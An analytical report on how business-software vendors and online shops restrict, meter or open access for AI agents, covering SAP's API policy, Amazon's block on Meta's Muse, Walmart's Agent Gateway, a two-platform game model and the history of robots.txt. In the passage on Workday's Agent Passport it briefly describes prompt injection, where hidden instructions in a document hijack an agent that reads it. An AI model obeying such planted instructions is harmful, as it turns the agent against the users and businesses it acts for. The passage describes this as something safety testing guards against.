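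The problem sounds real, but clause 2.2.2 doesn't match it well, because its restriction on agents applies at any volume. An agent breaks the policy by making three calls a day outside the approved routes, even though a conventional program may make three million for a documented purpose if it stays within the API's rate limits. In a sponsored article for VentureBeat, SAP's Anirban Majumdar points out that several SAP products have enforced rate limits for years. Techzine asks why SAP didn't simply tighten them.

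Majumdar also reports that a single query about an employee's manager and colleagues used 565,000 tokens, the units of text an AI model processes, through a standard MCP connection, and 80,000 through one that supplied business context. The cost fell from $1.70 to $0.24. This saving gives customers a good reason to choose the second connection, but it is weaker evidence about load on SAP, because tokens measure the AI model's work, and SAP's servers might have handled a similar number of requests in both cases.

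The security argument rests on attacks against the tools that connect agents to business systems. Majumdar cited Mini Shai-Hulud, an attack that planted malicious code in hundreds of software packages, including some that SAP developers use. Momm mentioned an attack involving LiteLLM, a program that many developers use to connect software to AI models. Human attackers were behind both, and SAP did not claim that an agent had misused a customer's access. Mini Shai-Hulud struck the same week SAP published the policy, so it can hardly have prompted SAP to write it.

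One of Majumdar's own arguments has little to do with load or security, though he rejects the view that the policy is mainly a commercial move. He writes that an agent that reads sales orders also learns how SAP represents a business, including how an order leads to a delivery, then a bill, then an entry in the accounts. SAP has spent five decades building that model and wants to stop outsiders from extracting it. A rival could use it to build a competing product. The policy also protects SAP's business by separately banning the use of the APIs for "competitive analysis".

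### What customers and analysts objected to

DSAG, the user group for SAP customers in German-speaking countries, responded within days. Its *New SAP API Policy* (2026), dated April 29, accepted that SAP had legitimate security concerns but said the restrictions seemed to go further than the technology required. Much of its criticism was about contracts. SAP listed the permitted APIs in an online catalogue and in product documentation, but had not clearly made either part of the contract. A customer could build a process on a permitted API without any assurance that the API would stay permitted. DSAG asked SAP to write protection for existing integrations into the policy, give customers more time and explain any charges well in advance.

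Customers couldn't tell when the rules would affect them. Gartner urged companies to check their integrations immediately, but DSAG understood that the policy would initially apply mainly to new customers and contracts.

Forrester, a research firm that advises technology buyers, was more hostile. About three weeks after the policy appeared, it predicted that SAP would use free access to make customers dependent and then charge them. SAP was letting customers build agents with its tool, run them and connect them through A2A for free until December 31, 2026, but had published no prices for 2027. Forrester advised customers to try the tools while they were free and to get price ceilings into any contract they signed in 2026.

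Forrester also thought SAP was restricting rivals because its own AI was behind. Techzine quotes a DSAG survey in which 3% of SAP customers used Joule in production, while 77% of the SAP customers active in AI used Microsoft Copilot. Thomas Saueressig, SAP's chief customer officer, disputed the figures because fewer than 100 organisations had taken part. He said 68% of Fortune 500 customers use SAP AI, but that figure covers AI features of every kind, not just Joule. Nobody outside SAP seems to know how widely customers use Joule.

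Customers had an older reason for suspicion. In 2017 a British judge ruled for SAP against the drinks company Diageo, whose staff and customers had reached SAP data through software from Salesforce. According to Techzine, more than £54 million was at stake. SAP had lost paid users to other companies' software, and it responded the next year with a new pricing model that charges for certain documents that outside systems create.

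### How SAP applied the policy

In practice SAP restricted agents much less than clause 2.2.2 suggests. By July it had prohibited only one interface outright, ODP-RFC, which some companies use to copy large amounts of data out of SAP. It released a security patch on June 9 that, as SecurityBridge explains, limits the interface to SAP's own permitted applications. Customers who depend on the interface can suspend the block until December 31, 2026.

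ODP-RFC mostly feeds data warehouses and reporting tools, so SAP's one hard technical block was aimed at bulk copying. SAP relied on monitoring, rate limits and conversations with customers to enforce its rule on agents. In its slides, the company rules out automatic blocks and promises to discuss a customer's use before restricting it.

Forrester warned that a manufacturer copying finance data from SAP into Microsoft's analytics software would have to switch to a route where SAP charges for traffic. ASUG later reported that customers may instead get the same data through a different interface, ODP over OData, which SAP has no plans to restrict. Switching still takes work but doesn't require SAP's new products.

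SAP also loosened its position on MCP. In May, Saueressig told Techzine that agents had to go through A2A and Joule. By the end of June, SAP had started letting customers connect agents through MCP servers from other companies or ones they build themselves. Momm warned that customers would do so at "their own risk".

SAP's technical guidance requires the customer to authenticate every connection, respect the rate limits of the underlying APIs and log what the agent does. The server must exchange the user's login for a new credential that identifies both the agent and the user and allows only what the task requires. An invoice agent could then pay invoices but not change salaries. The server may not pass the login itself on to SAP, because the agent would then receive all of the user's permissions. The customer is responsible if anything goes wrong.

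Those are sensible security measures, and customers can meet them without buying SAP's gateway, which suggests that SAP wasn't only trying to charge for access. But the original policy seems broader than security required, since SAP found a way to admit these agents within about two months.

SAP's written rules still aren't entirely consistent. Its guidance permits outside MCP servers only if customers follow the API policy in full, including the section that contains clause 2.2.2. Presumably the guidance counts as an approved route, because SAP lists it among its reference designs. Yet *Model Context Protocol Adapter*, an SAP developer manual, warns that SAP's own adapter, which exposes custom applications to agents, is not an approved route under clause 2.2.2. When a participant in the June webinar noted that SAP's FAQ took a more practical tone than the strict policy, SAP replied that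 the policy sets the legal framework and the FAQ explains how to work within it.

On October 30, Tredger (2026) reported in *SAP beefs up Business AI Platform and Joule* that Philipp Herzig, SAP's chief technology officer, had described an "open strategy" towards other companies' agents. Herzig said that SAP's agent gateway provides "full interoperability" and that customers can register outside agents in a central directory and make them compliant. By "open", SAP means that outside agents are welcome on its terms, and the latest version of its policy still contains clause 2.2.2.

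SAP therefore remains at "approved route only" on the five-step scale, although it has widened the routes. System load and control of its data explain the original policy better than security alone, and nothing suggests that an agent incident prompted it. The 2027 prices will show more about the revenue motive. If SAP charges heavily for connections through its own gateway but leaves customer-run MCP servers free, customers can avoid the charge. Heavy charges for both would mean Forrester was largely right.

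### eBay and Amazon

eBay put its ban in its user agreement. The version that took effect on February 20, 2026 forbids people to use automated tools on the site without eBay's prior permission. As examples it names "buy-for-me agents", "LLM-driven bots" and "any end-to-end flow that attempts to place orders without human review" (an LLM is a large language model, the kind of AI behind most agents). A shopper who approves each purchase might escape the last of these descriptions, but the assistant that finds the goods could still be an "LLM-driven bot".

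The clause gives no reason and mentions no incident. When Amazon added AI bots to its robots.txt file in August 2025, Digiday noted that eBay and Walmart had made no such change. Within six months, eBay had gone from tolerating AI crawlers to banning shopping agents by name. Because eBay can grant permission, it may also be preparing to choose partners. Its policy would then be "approved route only" for those partners and a ban for everyone else.

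Amazon went further and imposed a technical block on Muse, an agent Meta launched in September 2026 that can complete purchases for its users. According to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), Amazon asked Meta to leave its store out of the service and Meta declined. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, reported the block on September 20. When Muse tries to shop on Amazon, a pop-up window now appears stating that the agent has no authorisation.

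Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency, objecting that Muse captured customers' login details and shopped without disclosing that it was an agent or which company ran it. Meta had said that Muse cannot see a user's password, because a separate secure store holds it. Both accounts could be accurate. For Amazon, the danger is that another company holds its customers' passwords at all, since a thief could steal them from the store even if Muse cannot see them.

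Muse also differs from Perplexity's Comet because it runs in Meta's cloud, so Meta's machines contact Amazon directly. In the Comet case, the customer's own browser contacted Amazon, which is largely why the Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction against Perplexity. Amazon might therefore have a stronger hacking claim against Meta than it has against Perplexity.

Rijo (2026) reports in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* that Meta began attaching a cryptographic signature to some of Muse's requests around October 12, though few requests carried one by the end of the month. If identification is Amazon's main complaint, Amazon should become more willing to admit Muse as signed requests become normal. But Amazon's spokesman also told Forbes that such services should "respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate". A signature would not satisfy that demand,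 because Amazon wants to be able to refuse an agent even when it knows whose agent it is.

Amazon has a strong financial reason for that wish. It earned $68 billion from advertising in the year before the block, about a tenth of its revenue, according to TechSpot. Many of those adverts appear among search results and on product pages. Southern (2026), in *Meta's Muse Now Sends Most AI Agent Requests One Security Firm Sees*, reports that most of the agent requests a security firm observed in one month went to product and search pages, with fewer going to checkout. Human shoppers also look at many pages for each purchase, so the pattern isn't surprising, but it means that agents do much of their work on the kinds of pages where Amazon shows adverts.

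EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* also interprets Amazon's earlier moves against OpenAI's bots as a defence of its territory and advertising revenue. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, seemed to find resistance understandable. When asked in autumn 2025 whether Amazon would agree to sell through ChatGPT as Walmart had, he replied, "If I were them, I would fight back" (Modern Retail, *The Amazon Effect*, 2025).

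Amazon also has its own shopping agent, Buy for Me, which since April 2025 has ordered goods from other companies' websites for some customers. Amazon lets those companies opt out, so it can argue that it holds Meta to the standard it follows itself. Still, it evidently doesn't consider buying by agent too dangerous in general. It may have real security concerns about Muse, especially about the stored passwords, but its commercial motive alone would have been enough for it to object.

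### Confirmed blocks and failed errands

In October, users of Muse and similar agents began to report failures on many other sites. Some of these failures were caused by deliberate restrictions and others were accidental.

Yelp's restriction is deliberate. *What websites blocking AI agents means for your work* (Owen, 2026) summarises The Verge's report of October 17, in which Yelp confirmed that agents need a paid licence. Since an agent can gain access by paying, security is an unlikely motive. Neely calls the rule "a price list, not a principle". Yelp depends on its reviews and the adverts around them, and an agent that reads out the three best restaurants nearby gives the user the reviews without the adverts. In the same report, JPMorgan Chase and Charles Schwab cite security for their blocks, which is a more plausible motive for a bank.

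Delta has cited only a missing integration for agent bookings, so it belongs with the uncertain cases unless it confirms a ban.

There is less evidence about Cars.com and Amtrak, the American passenger railway. Neely says only that users had reported new blocks there. When an agent gives up, its user usually can't tell whether the site has a policy against agents or the agent failed a test for robots. Such accidental failures may become rarer. According to ClawBeat's *The next hurdle for AI agents* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report of October 6, Meta, Walmart, the payments company Stripe and others have begun work on an open standard for how agents deal with businesses.

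A count of restrictions should therefore include Amazon, eBay and Yelp, and leave out Cars.com and Amtrak until the companies confirm a policy. Counting every errand an agent failed to complete would make restrictions seem to surge in October. Part of that surge may reflect Muse's arrival in September, after which far more people were sending agents to websites that had always guarded against bots.

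### Slack and LinkedIn

Slack, Salesforce's workplace messaging service, tightened its API rules on May 29, 2025. The new terms forbid bulk export of messages through the API and the use of Slack data to train large language models. Slack also cut the rate at which commercial apps outside its marketplace can read conversations to one request a minute, with 15 messages per request. At that rate, an app needs about 46 days to read a million messages. The lower limit covers conventional apps as well as agents, but it hurts AI search tools such as Glean most because they depend on reading a company's whole history.

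Salesforce said it made the change to handle customers' data carefully, which is plausible because Slack reviews the apps in its marketplace. Load is a poor explanation, because Slack let companies' own internal apps keep much higher limits, at 50 or more requests a minute and up to 1,000 messages per request, and delivering a message puts the same load on Slack whoever wrote the app. The rule does prevent another company's AI product from copying the conversations and answering questions about them outside Slack, and Salesforce sells competing AI tools. The policy is odd given that Salesforce owns a platform that ranks among the most open to agents.

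LinkedIn's restriction is much older. Its user agreement bars members from using "bots or other unauthorized automated methods" to enter the site, send messages or collect contacts. The company was already fighting scrapers in court years before anyone could use an AI agent on the site, so its rule applies to agents but wasn't a response to them. Counting LinkedIn among the platforms that restricted agents before any incident would be correct by date, but it would exaggerate how many platforms considered agents and decided to restrict them. Many websites probably have similar clauses that they wrote to stop spammers.

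The table lists these platforms. Its last column covers only incidents in which an agent caused harm, and its entries for Yelp and Delta rely on press reports of what the companies said.

| Platform | Date | Step on the access scale | Stated reason | Did it name an agent incident? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | Before AI agents | Banned without permission | Unauthorised automation | No |
| Slack | May 29, 2025 | Approved route only, for commercial apps reading messages at useful speed | Care of customers' data | No |
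| eBay | February 20, 2026 | Banned without permission | None in the clause | No |
| SAP | April 2026, loosened by July | Approved route only | Load and security | No, but it cited attacks on software suppliers |
| Amazon (Muse) | September 2026 | Banned | Security, privacy and transparency | No |
| Yelp | Reported October 2026 | Metered, through a paid licence | Agents must license its data | None reported |
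| Delta | Reported October 2026 | Unclear | No integration for agent bookings | None reported |

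## Openness as a competitive strategy

A platform that keeps agents out may lose business to one that lets them in. A business software company loses the sale when the customer is choosing a product. If two accounting systems cost the same, a small manufacturer that wants an agent to pay its invoices will choose the one the agent can use. An online shop can lose a sale after the agent has started shopping. If an agent looking for a pushchair gets stuck at one shop, it buys from another, and the shopper may never learn that the first shop charged less.

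If enough business shifts to platforms that admit AI agents, most platforms will probably stay open until an incident scares their operators into restricting access. In 2026, several large companies acted as though they expected this shift.

### Salesforce without the screens

Salesforce's main product tracks a company's customers and sales. In April 2026, Salesforce announced Headless 360, which lets agents use that product without its usual screens. Salesforce says the change exposes everything it has built over 25 years as an API, an MCP tool or a typed command. The release included more than 60 new MCP tools and more than 30 "skills", which are ready-made instructions for coding agents. Customers can connect ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, even though Salesforce sells its own agents.

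An outside agent inherits the permissions that the customer has already set up in Salesforce, so a junior salesperson's agent cannot open records that the salesperson cannot. These permissions don't prevent mistakes in the actions they allow, so the agent of a manager who may approve discounts can approve a hundred bad ones.

Techzine points out that an agent can also start a fixed workflow directly, and Salesforce then carries out the same steps every time. A company would want that consistency for a disputed card payment, which involves several financial systems.

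Constellation Research's *Why Salesforce Headless 360 matters* predicted that other vendors would copy Salesforce. It also warned that vendors whose software no longer needs a screen will have to earn money from use. ServiceNow announced a similar product within weeks, with a charge attached.

### Shops that let Muse in

According to PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp* (2026), Meta's agent Muse opens its own browser and pays with a card generated for each transaction. CBS News' *Meta's Muse personal agent is a hit* (2026) reported that Muse was at the top of the App Store two weeks after its launch on September 8, 2026. Because Muse was so popular, shops suddenly had to decide how to treat it.

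Shopify, whose software runs online shops for other companies, gave Muse access on the day Muse launched. Purva (2026) explains in *Shopify Adds Meta as an AI Commerce Channel in Agentic Storefronts* that merchants' products became available to Meta by default. Each merchant can withdraw its catalogue or require customers to pay on the merchant's own site. Otherwise, Muse can search the catalogue and pay through Shop Pay, Shopify's checkout service. Shopify makes much of its money from subscriptions and payment fees, so it gains when merchants sell more and has less advertising revenue to protect than Amazon.

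Many of these merchants became open to Muse by default, without making any decision. Muse can also pay through the payments company Stripe, using its Link wallet at over a million businesses and a single-use virtual card elsewhere. A count of open shops would therefore include many that have no policy on agents.

After experimenting for a year, Walmart announced in October 2025 that customers would be able to buy its goods inside ChatGPT (Walmart, 2025). OpenAI later scaled back that checkout feature. Walmart then began to take ChatGPT's shoppers into its own environment, with its own payment system and loyalty scheme, Grocery Dive reports.

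By late September 2026, within days of Amazon's block on Muse, Walmart had announced a partnership with Meta (Сизов, 2026, *Walmart впроваджує агентську комерцію, запускаючи власний Agent Gateway*). Companies of that size rarely negotiate a partnership in a few days, so the block probably didn't prompt it. But the block made the partnership more valuable, since Muse's users could no longer use it to buy from Walmart's biggest rival.

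On October 21, Walmart's *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (2026) introduced an Agent Gateway, Agent Profiles and new terms for agents. The gateway connects ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Muse directly to Walmart's systems. According to EconoTimes' *Walmart Prepares AI Shopping Gateway With Customer Purchase Controls* (2026), Walmart says it introduced the gateway because its ordinary site can be slow and error-prone for automated programs.

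Customers use the profiles to authorise each agent separately. PYMNTS's *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026) reports that customers can cap an agent's spending at $50, $100 or $200, or approve every order. KSL's *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* adds that agents never see the customer's card details and that Walmart can block any agent that breaks its rules.

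Walmart keeps a good deal of control under this arrangement. It decides which products Muse can choose from, and neither shoppers nor sellers can see how it ranks them (Manic, 2026, *Your AI Shopping Assistant Chooses From What The Store Hands It*). A shop in that position could sell places on the list, much as it sells adverts now. Amazon might find such a gateway less threatening to its advertising than an agent that reads the pages directly.

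Other retailers have followed at different speeds. Home Depot's chief information officer, Angie Brown, has said the chain will admit agents that identify themselves and the customer they act for, according to PYMNTS. Home Depot is discussing with Meta how Muse should do this. Meta took Muse to the UK in late November with eight retail partners, including ASOS and Marks and Spencer, according to AiSeek's *Meta brings Muse to the UK* (2026).

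Merchants seem to believe that they depend on agents more than agents depend on them. In a survey that PYMNTS cites, 80% of merchants expected to pay a fee or commission on sales made through agents. In business software, by contrast, customers pay the platform when their agents use it.

### Charging as a middle position

ServiceNow sells software that runs a company's internal procedures, such as resetting passwords or setting up accounts for new employees. In May 2026 it announced Action Fabric, which opens this software to AI agents. *ServiceNow opens its full system of action to every AI Agent* (Panchbhai, 2026) is the company's own account of how it works. If an employee asks Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for access to a shared folder, Claude sends the request through ServiceNow's MCP server. ServiceNow checks identity and permissions, sends the request to the right manager for approval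 and records what happened. The action also uses some of the credit the customer buys for ServiceNow's own AI products.

Observers have described this product in opposite ways. Reworked's *ServiceNow Launches Action Fabric* calls it "An Open Door for Outside Agents". The Information calls it a "tollgate" and quotes JPMorgan analyst Mark Murphy, who considers the charge essentially a tax on customers who use outside agents. Josh Bersin's *ServiceNow Bets Big on Enterprise AI With Vision of Managing Everything* (2026) compares it to a traffic cop.

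The two accounts of ServiceNow's Action Fabric mostly agree on the facts but compare it with different starting points. Techzine's *The UI is dead, long live the agent* (2026) explains that customers had built tens of thousands of workflows that were previously accessible only through ServiceNow's own interface. Compared with that, Action Fabric opens up access. *Enterprise Software Giants Are Changing the Rules on AI Agent Access* (Carey, 2026) focuses on companies that had already connected outside AI tools to ServiceNow and now face a charge that did not exist when they built the connection.

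Sources disagree on whether agents must use the new layer. Carey calls it mandatory, and The Information reports that agents will have to go through it, but Techzine says ServiceNow does not block direct access to its APIs. ServiceNow is therefore at least "metered" on the five-step scale, and at "approved route only" if Carey is right.

This changes the opening count of eight companies, in which ServiceNow was one of three that looked open. If metering counts as a restriction, six of the eight now restrict agents, up from five. If the count includes only companies that require agents to use approved routes, the number is four or five, depending on who is right about Action Fabric.

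Charging for agents' actions can replace the revenue a vendor loses when customers need fewer logins. The manufacturer that replaced most of its clerks with an agent cut its monthly bill by $4,000. If the agent carries out 8,000 actions a month, the vendor could recover that amount by charging 50 cents for each. ServiceNow hopes to do more than replace lost revenue. Panchbhai cites a forecast by the research firm IDC that the number of active agents will grow from about 28.6 million in 2025 to over 2.2 billion in 2030, and describes each one as a channel into the platform. A company that expects to charge for the actions of so many more agents has little reason to ban them.

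Workday has a safety test for outside agents and will probably charge for their access. Its software handles payroll, staff records and finance for more than 11,500 organisations, so it qualifies as a critical software platform. In June 2026 it announced Agent-Ready Tools, several hundred connectors that let outside agents look up a record, change a benefit or trigger an approval (Workday, 2026). Agents act under Workday's existing permissions and leave an audit trail.

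The Information names Workday and HubSpot, which sells marketing software, among the companies that have detailed plans to charge for agents' access to data. Carey reported on May 12 that Workday had not announced a specific price, and the June announcement gave none. PYMNTS's *ServiceNow, SAP and Workday Make AI Agents Pay to Play* (2026) reports that Workday's chief executive, Aneel Bhusri, had said charging for agents offered considerable financial upside.

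Workday says its safety test, Agent Passport, will check every agent before it goes into use, whether Workday or another company built it, and that it will monitor the agent afterwards. The tests cover attacks such as prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document to hijack an agent that reads it. An agent that might pay a forged invoice should have to pass such a test. Testing Workday's own agents too makes Agent Passport look more like a safety measure than a way to exclude rivals.

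Agent Passport has weak points. Cisco, a maker of networking and security products, is the only outside tester at launch. ERP Today's *Gatekeeping Enterprise AI?* (2026) reports that Workday is still working out who is accountable if an agent passes and later misbehaves. Workday expected to make the passport generally available only at the end of 2026.

Datadog, whose software monitors other companies' systems, limits agents' use of its MCP server instead of charging for it. Customers' agents may make up to 5,000 requests a day and 50,000 a month, though exceptions are possible. An agent that made 5,000 requests every day would reach the monthly limit after ten days.

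| Platform | What outside agents can do | Main condition | Step on the access scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salesforce | Read data and run workflows | Existing permissions | Open |
| Shopify | Search the catalogue and buy | Merchants may opt out | Open by default |
| Home Depot | Shop for a customer | The agent names itself and the customer | Open to agents that identify themselves |
| ServiceNow | Run workflows | A charge for each action | Metered, or approved route only if Action Fabric is compulsory |
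| Workday | Act on staff and finance records | Workday's own tools, with a charge planned | Approved route only |
| Walmart | Search and buy | The gateway, with a spending cap or approval | Approved route only, in practice |

All six platforms present themselves as welcoming agents. Competition seems to have kept them from banning agents, but four still set a condition that would count as a restriction under the broad definition. None of them cited an incident.

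### A game with two platforms

Whether a platform gains by staying open depends on how many customers would switch platforms, what it could earn by restricting access, and what an incident would cost. A simple game shows how these factors interact. The numbers are invented and are in millions of dollars a year.

Platforms A and B each start with a profit of 100 and choose to be open or restricted.

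- If only one is open, customers worth 12 move to it from the other.
- Restricting earns A an extra 8 and B an extra 4, from fees, protected advertising or sales of their own assistants.
- An incident would cost an open platform 200. If the chance in a given year is 1%, the expected loss is 2. A restricted platform avoids this loss.

For example, if A restricts and B stays open, A gets 100 − 12 + 8 = 96. At a 1% chance of an incident, B gets 100 + 12 − 2 = 110.

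| Choices | 1% chance of an incident | 3% chance | 5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both open | A 98, B 98 | A 94, B 94 | A 90, B 90 |
| A open, B restricted | A 110, B 92 | A 106, B 92 | A 102, B 92 |
| A restricted, B open | A 96, B 110 | A 96, B 106 | A 96, B 102 |
| Both restricted | A 108, B 104 | A 108, B 104 | A 108, B 104 |
| Stable outcome | Both open | A restricted, B open | Both restricted |

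An outcome is stable if neither platform could do better by changing its own choice. At 1%, A earns 98 by staying open and would earn 96 by restricting alone, so it stays open, and so does B. Both would earn more if both restricted, but that would not last, because either could then reopen and earn 110. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and customers who use agents benefit from it.

At 3%, A earns more by restricting (96 against 94). B is then the only open platform and earns 106, more than the 104 it would get by also restricting. At 5%, B restricts too.

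The general rule is that a platform stays open as long as

*m* > *f* + *pL*

where *m* is the value of the customers who would move, *f* is what restricting would earn, *p* is the yearly chance of an incident and *L* is what the incident would cost the platform. The outcome changes when *p* reaches (*m* − *f*)/*L*, which is 2% for A and 4% for B.

Amazon and Walmart seem to fit this split well. Amazon has far more advertising to protect than Walmart, so its *f* is larger. EMARKETER thinks Amazon's restrictions could protect its income in the near term but risk losing ground to Walmart. If *f* is larger than *m*, a platform restricts access even when it sees no chance of an incident.

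In this version, a rising risk closes platforms one at a time, starting with those that gain most from restricting. Suppose instead that the last open platform faces twice the expected loss, because thieves concentrate on it and its directors get blamed for standing out. A still restricts at 2%, but that leaves B alone with a doubled risk, so B also restricts at 2% instead of 4%. One modest rise in the perceived danger now closes both platforms at once. Incident-triggered convergence would look like this, and it depends on platforms being afraid to be the last one open.

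Platforms that charge agents are slower to restrict them. Suppose charging for each action earns a platform 6 but loses it customers worth 3 to a rival that charges nothing. Both platforms will then charge whether or not they fear an incident, because charging doesn't change how likely an agent is to go wrong. If a platform that restricts agents would lose customers worth 9 to one that charges, A now restricts when the chance of an incident reaches 3.5% instead of 2%, and B at 5.5% instead of 4%. On this reasoning, charging should spread before any incident and then delay stricter rules.

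An approved route can also reduce the loss itself. With Walmart's cap, an agent that goes wrong can spend at most $200 before the customer has to step in. The game allows only full restriction or none, so it understates how attractive such a compromise is.

### Where competition is weak

The argument for openness holds only if customers can leave. A shopper can switch to another shop in a few seconds, but a manufacturer may need years to replace the software that holds its accounts. In the game, if only customers worth 3 would move, both platforms would restrict access even with no risk of an incident.

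Besides its dispute with Diageo, SAP pursued the brewer AB InBev for a reported $600 million over indirect use of its software, according to Techzine, and the two companies eventually settled. Despite these disputes, SAP still runs the accounts of many of the world's largest companies. Customers' dependence on a platform makes it both critical and hard to leave, so competition does least to keep agents' access open where misuse could do the most damage. SAP's April policy fits this pattern, although Salesforce and ServiceNow are also hard to replace and chose differently.

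Dominant shops have a similar advantage. When Amazon blocks Muse, a loyal customer may open Amazon's app and buy the pushchair by hand, so Amazon keeps the sale and also shows the customer its adverts. A smaller shop can't count on customers doing this. When a dominant platform closes, regulators may have to press it to reopen, as they did with WhatsApp.

How much an incident costs a platform also depends on who bears the loss. If an agent pays a forged invoice, the manufacturer may lose the money while the accounting platform may lose only some goodwill. Suppose the platforms in the game bear only a quarter of the 200 and customers bear the rest. A then restricts when the chance of an incident reaches 8%, and B when it reaches 16%. At a 10% chance, the expected loss from an incident on B is 20 a year, which is more than all the customers who might move are worth, but B stays open because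 it bears only a quarter of that loss.

A bank that must refund a stolen payment bears more of the loss, so it has reason to restrict agent access sooner. A court ruling or a new liability rule could give other platforms the same reason, even if agents go wrong no more often than before.

### Have customers moved?

There is little evidence so far that agent access has changed where people buy. Muse's popularity shows that many people wanted to try it, but *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* (Sataua, 2026) reports that most consumers do not trust AI enough to let it spend their money. In a survey described in EMARKETER's *Meta tests AI shopping tool*, only 2% of US digital buyers said they began their product searches with an AI assistant or chatbot. That survey predates Muse, so the share may well be higher now.

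Walmart opened its Black Friday offers to Muse in November, but no figures for the resulting sales seem to have appeared by early December. Sales figures alone would not show how many customers Walmart had won from Amazon, because someone who bought a television at Walmart through Muse might have bought it there anyway.

Many shops could not yet benefit much from being open to agents. Only 15% of merchants in another survey cited by PYMNTS had product data ready for agents to read.

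PYMNTS wrote in May 2026 that neither charging for agent access nor SAP's stricter approach had been tested at scale on buyers of business software. Since then, no large company appears to have said publicly that it changed vendors because of agent access. Salesforce quotes a satisfied customer, Andrew Russo of BACA Systems, who says his teams now work inside the tools they use every day. But Russo was already a customer, and nothing in the quotation suggests that Headless 360 won his company's business.

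Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, has warned that software vendors who try to protect their existing customers risk losing ground. Garman sells computing power to AI companies, so he has an interest in seeing agents spread. His advice is also slightly at odds with Amazon's own shop, which blocks Muse.

Vendors have made most of the changes to contracts. Carey describes them "unilaterally" closing the gap between old licences and use by agents, and advises customers to measure what their agents do before they negotiate. A later article in The Information discusses whether vendors can keep charging without angering customers who believe they already own the data.

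The best sign of customers' influence is that SAP decided to allow customer-run MCP servers about two months after it published its policy. The customers who objected had not left, and most could not have left in that time. Large companies often sign multi-year software contracts, so those unhappy with the spring 2026 rules may not have a real chance to switch vendors until 2027 or later.

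## Robots.txt and bot policies

Website owners had to decide which bots to admit long before AI agents could shop online. In 1994, after a series of server overloads, developers of early web robots agreed to obey robots.txt. From August 2023, many sites used the file to disallow AI companies' crawlers, although no single incident prompted them to do so.

### Overloaded servers

The robots of 1993 were programs that fetched a web page, then the pages it linked to, and so on. Researchers used them to count servers and build early search indexes. The servers were often slow, and a robot that requested pages too quickly could make them unusable for everyone else.

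In February 1994 Martijn Koster, an engineer at the British company Nexor, emailed the main mailing list for web developers to propose a standard way for server owners to indicate whether robots could visit, and which parts of a server they could visit (*Important*, 1994). The proposal required no changes to servers or browsers, and Koster reported that the major robot authors were in favour. Most robot authors agreed on a text by June 30. Three days later, Koster reported in *ANNOUNCE* (1994) that most working robots already used the standard or would soon.

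The agreement took about four months. The small number of robots probably helped, as did Koster's public list of all the ones he knew about. Known Agents, a company that sells tools for monitoring bots, now tracks more than 2,000 AI-related bots alone, according to *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots* (Deck, 2026).

A popular story traces robots.txt to a single program. In jmason.ie's *Obituary* (2025), a mock death notice for robots.txt, a faulty crawler called Websnarf crashes Koster's server and the file is created on February 1, 1994. The novelist Charles Stross has claimed that his own badly behaved crawler provoked Koster. In a 2019 post quoted by TinyFish, a web-automation company, Koster did recall a crawler that in September 1993 was fetching pages "at an enormous rate, in the order of 1 document per second".

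One crawler may well have annoyed Koster into acting, but documents from the time describe a wider problem. The Web Robots Pages' *A Standard for Robot Exclusion* (1994), the text robot authors agreed on, refers to several incidents in 1993 and 1994. Some robots swamped servers with rapid requests or fetched the same files repeatedly. Others followed endless trees of pages or triggered scripts with side effects, such as voting. In March 1994, Koster's *ALIWEB* (1994) noted that such problems regularly caused heated debates.

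The crash that Koster described in most detail happened in April 1995, about ten months after robot authors agreed on the robots.txt standard. Koster (1995) wrote in *Robots in the Web* that a robot had visited his site the week he was writing, and that the server failed after 170 consecutive requests.

Robots.txt therefore came after minor harm. Slow pages and occasional restarts were a nuisance, but nobody seems to have lost enough money or data for it to count as a major incident today.

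### Three lines of robots.txt

A website puts the file at a fixed address, and a crawler is supposed to read it before fetching anything else. A short one might look like this:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
Allow: /press/
```

The first line names GPTBot, the crawler OpenAI uses to collect training data. The second bars it from the whole site, since every path on the site starts with a slash. The third makes an exception for press releases. When two rules conflict, the crawler follows the rule with the longer matching path, so GPTBot may read only the pages under /press/. A crawler the file doesn't name follows the rules for "*", which stands for all other robots. If the file has no such rules, that crawler may go anywhere.

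Koster later said in eWeek's *No Bots Allowed!* that the standard's main aim was to protect weak servers from out-of-control bots, and that it was never meant simply to bar robots from particular content. Still, the 1994 text includes an example, labelled "go away", that closes a whole site to every robot, so site owners could use the file to protect their content from the start.

The standard had no official status for 28 years. Google's *Formalizing the Robots Exclusion Protocol Specification* (2019) proposed giving it one, and the Internet Engineering Task Force published the rules as RFC 9309 in September 2022. The new version kept the 1994 rules and added details they had left out. For example, crawlers must read at least the first 500 kibibytes of a file and may normally reuse a saved copy for up to 24 hours. RFC 9309 also states that its rules "are not a form of access authorization".

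### Blocking AI crawlers after August 2023

AI companies had trained models on web pages for years before most site owners knew which programs were collecting their pages. In August 2023 OpenAI published the name of its crawler, GPTBot, and said it would obey robots.txt, so any site could now refuse it with two lines of text.

News sites reacted quickly. Richard Fletcher of the Reuters Institute found that by the end of 2023, 48% of the most widely used news websites in ten countries were blocking OpenAI's crawlers.

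*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) examined 14,000 web domains that supplied text to three large training collections, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. The domains included the largest contributors and a random sample, and the study used archived copies to track changes in their robots.txt files and terms of service. Within a single year, robots.txt rules put about 5% of all the text in C4 off limits to AI crawlers, and 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted 45% of C4. These percentages are shares of text, so sites with more text count for more.

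*Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) extended the history to September 2025 for the million most visited websites. The share of sites blocking Googlebot, which builds Google's search index, stayed flat from January 2023, while the share blocking GPTBot rose after OpenAI's announcement. By September 2025, 10.6% of the sites blocked GPTBot completely, compared with 4.0% for Googlebot.

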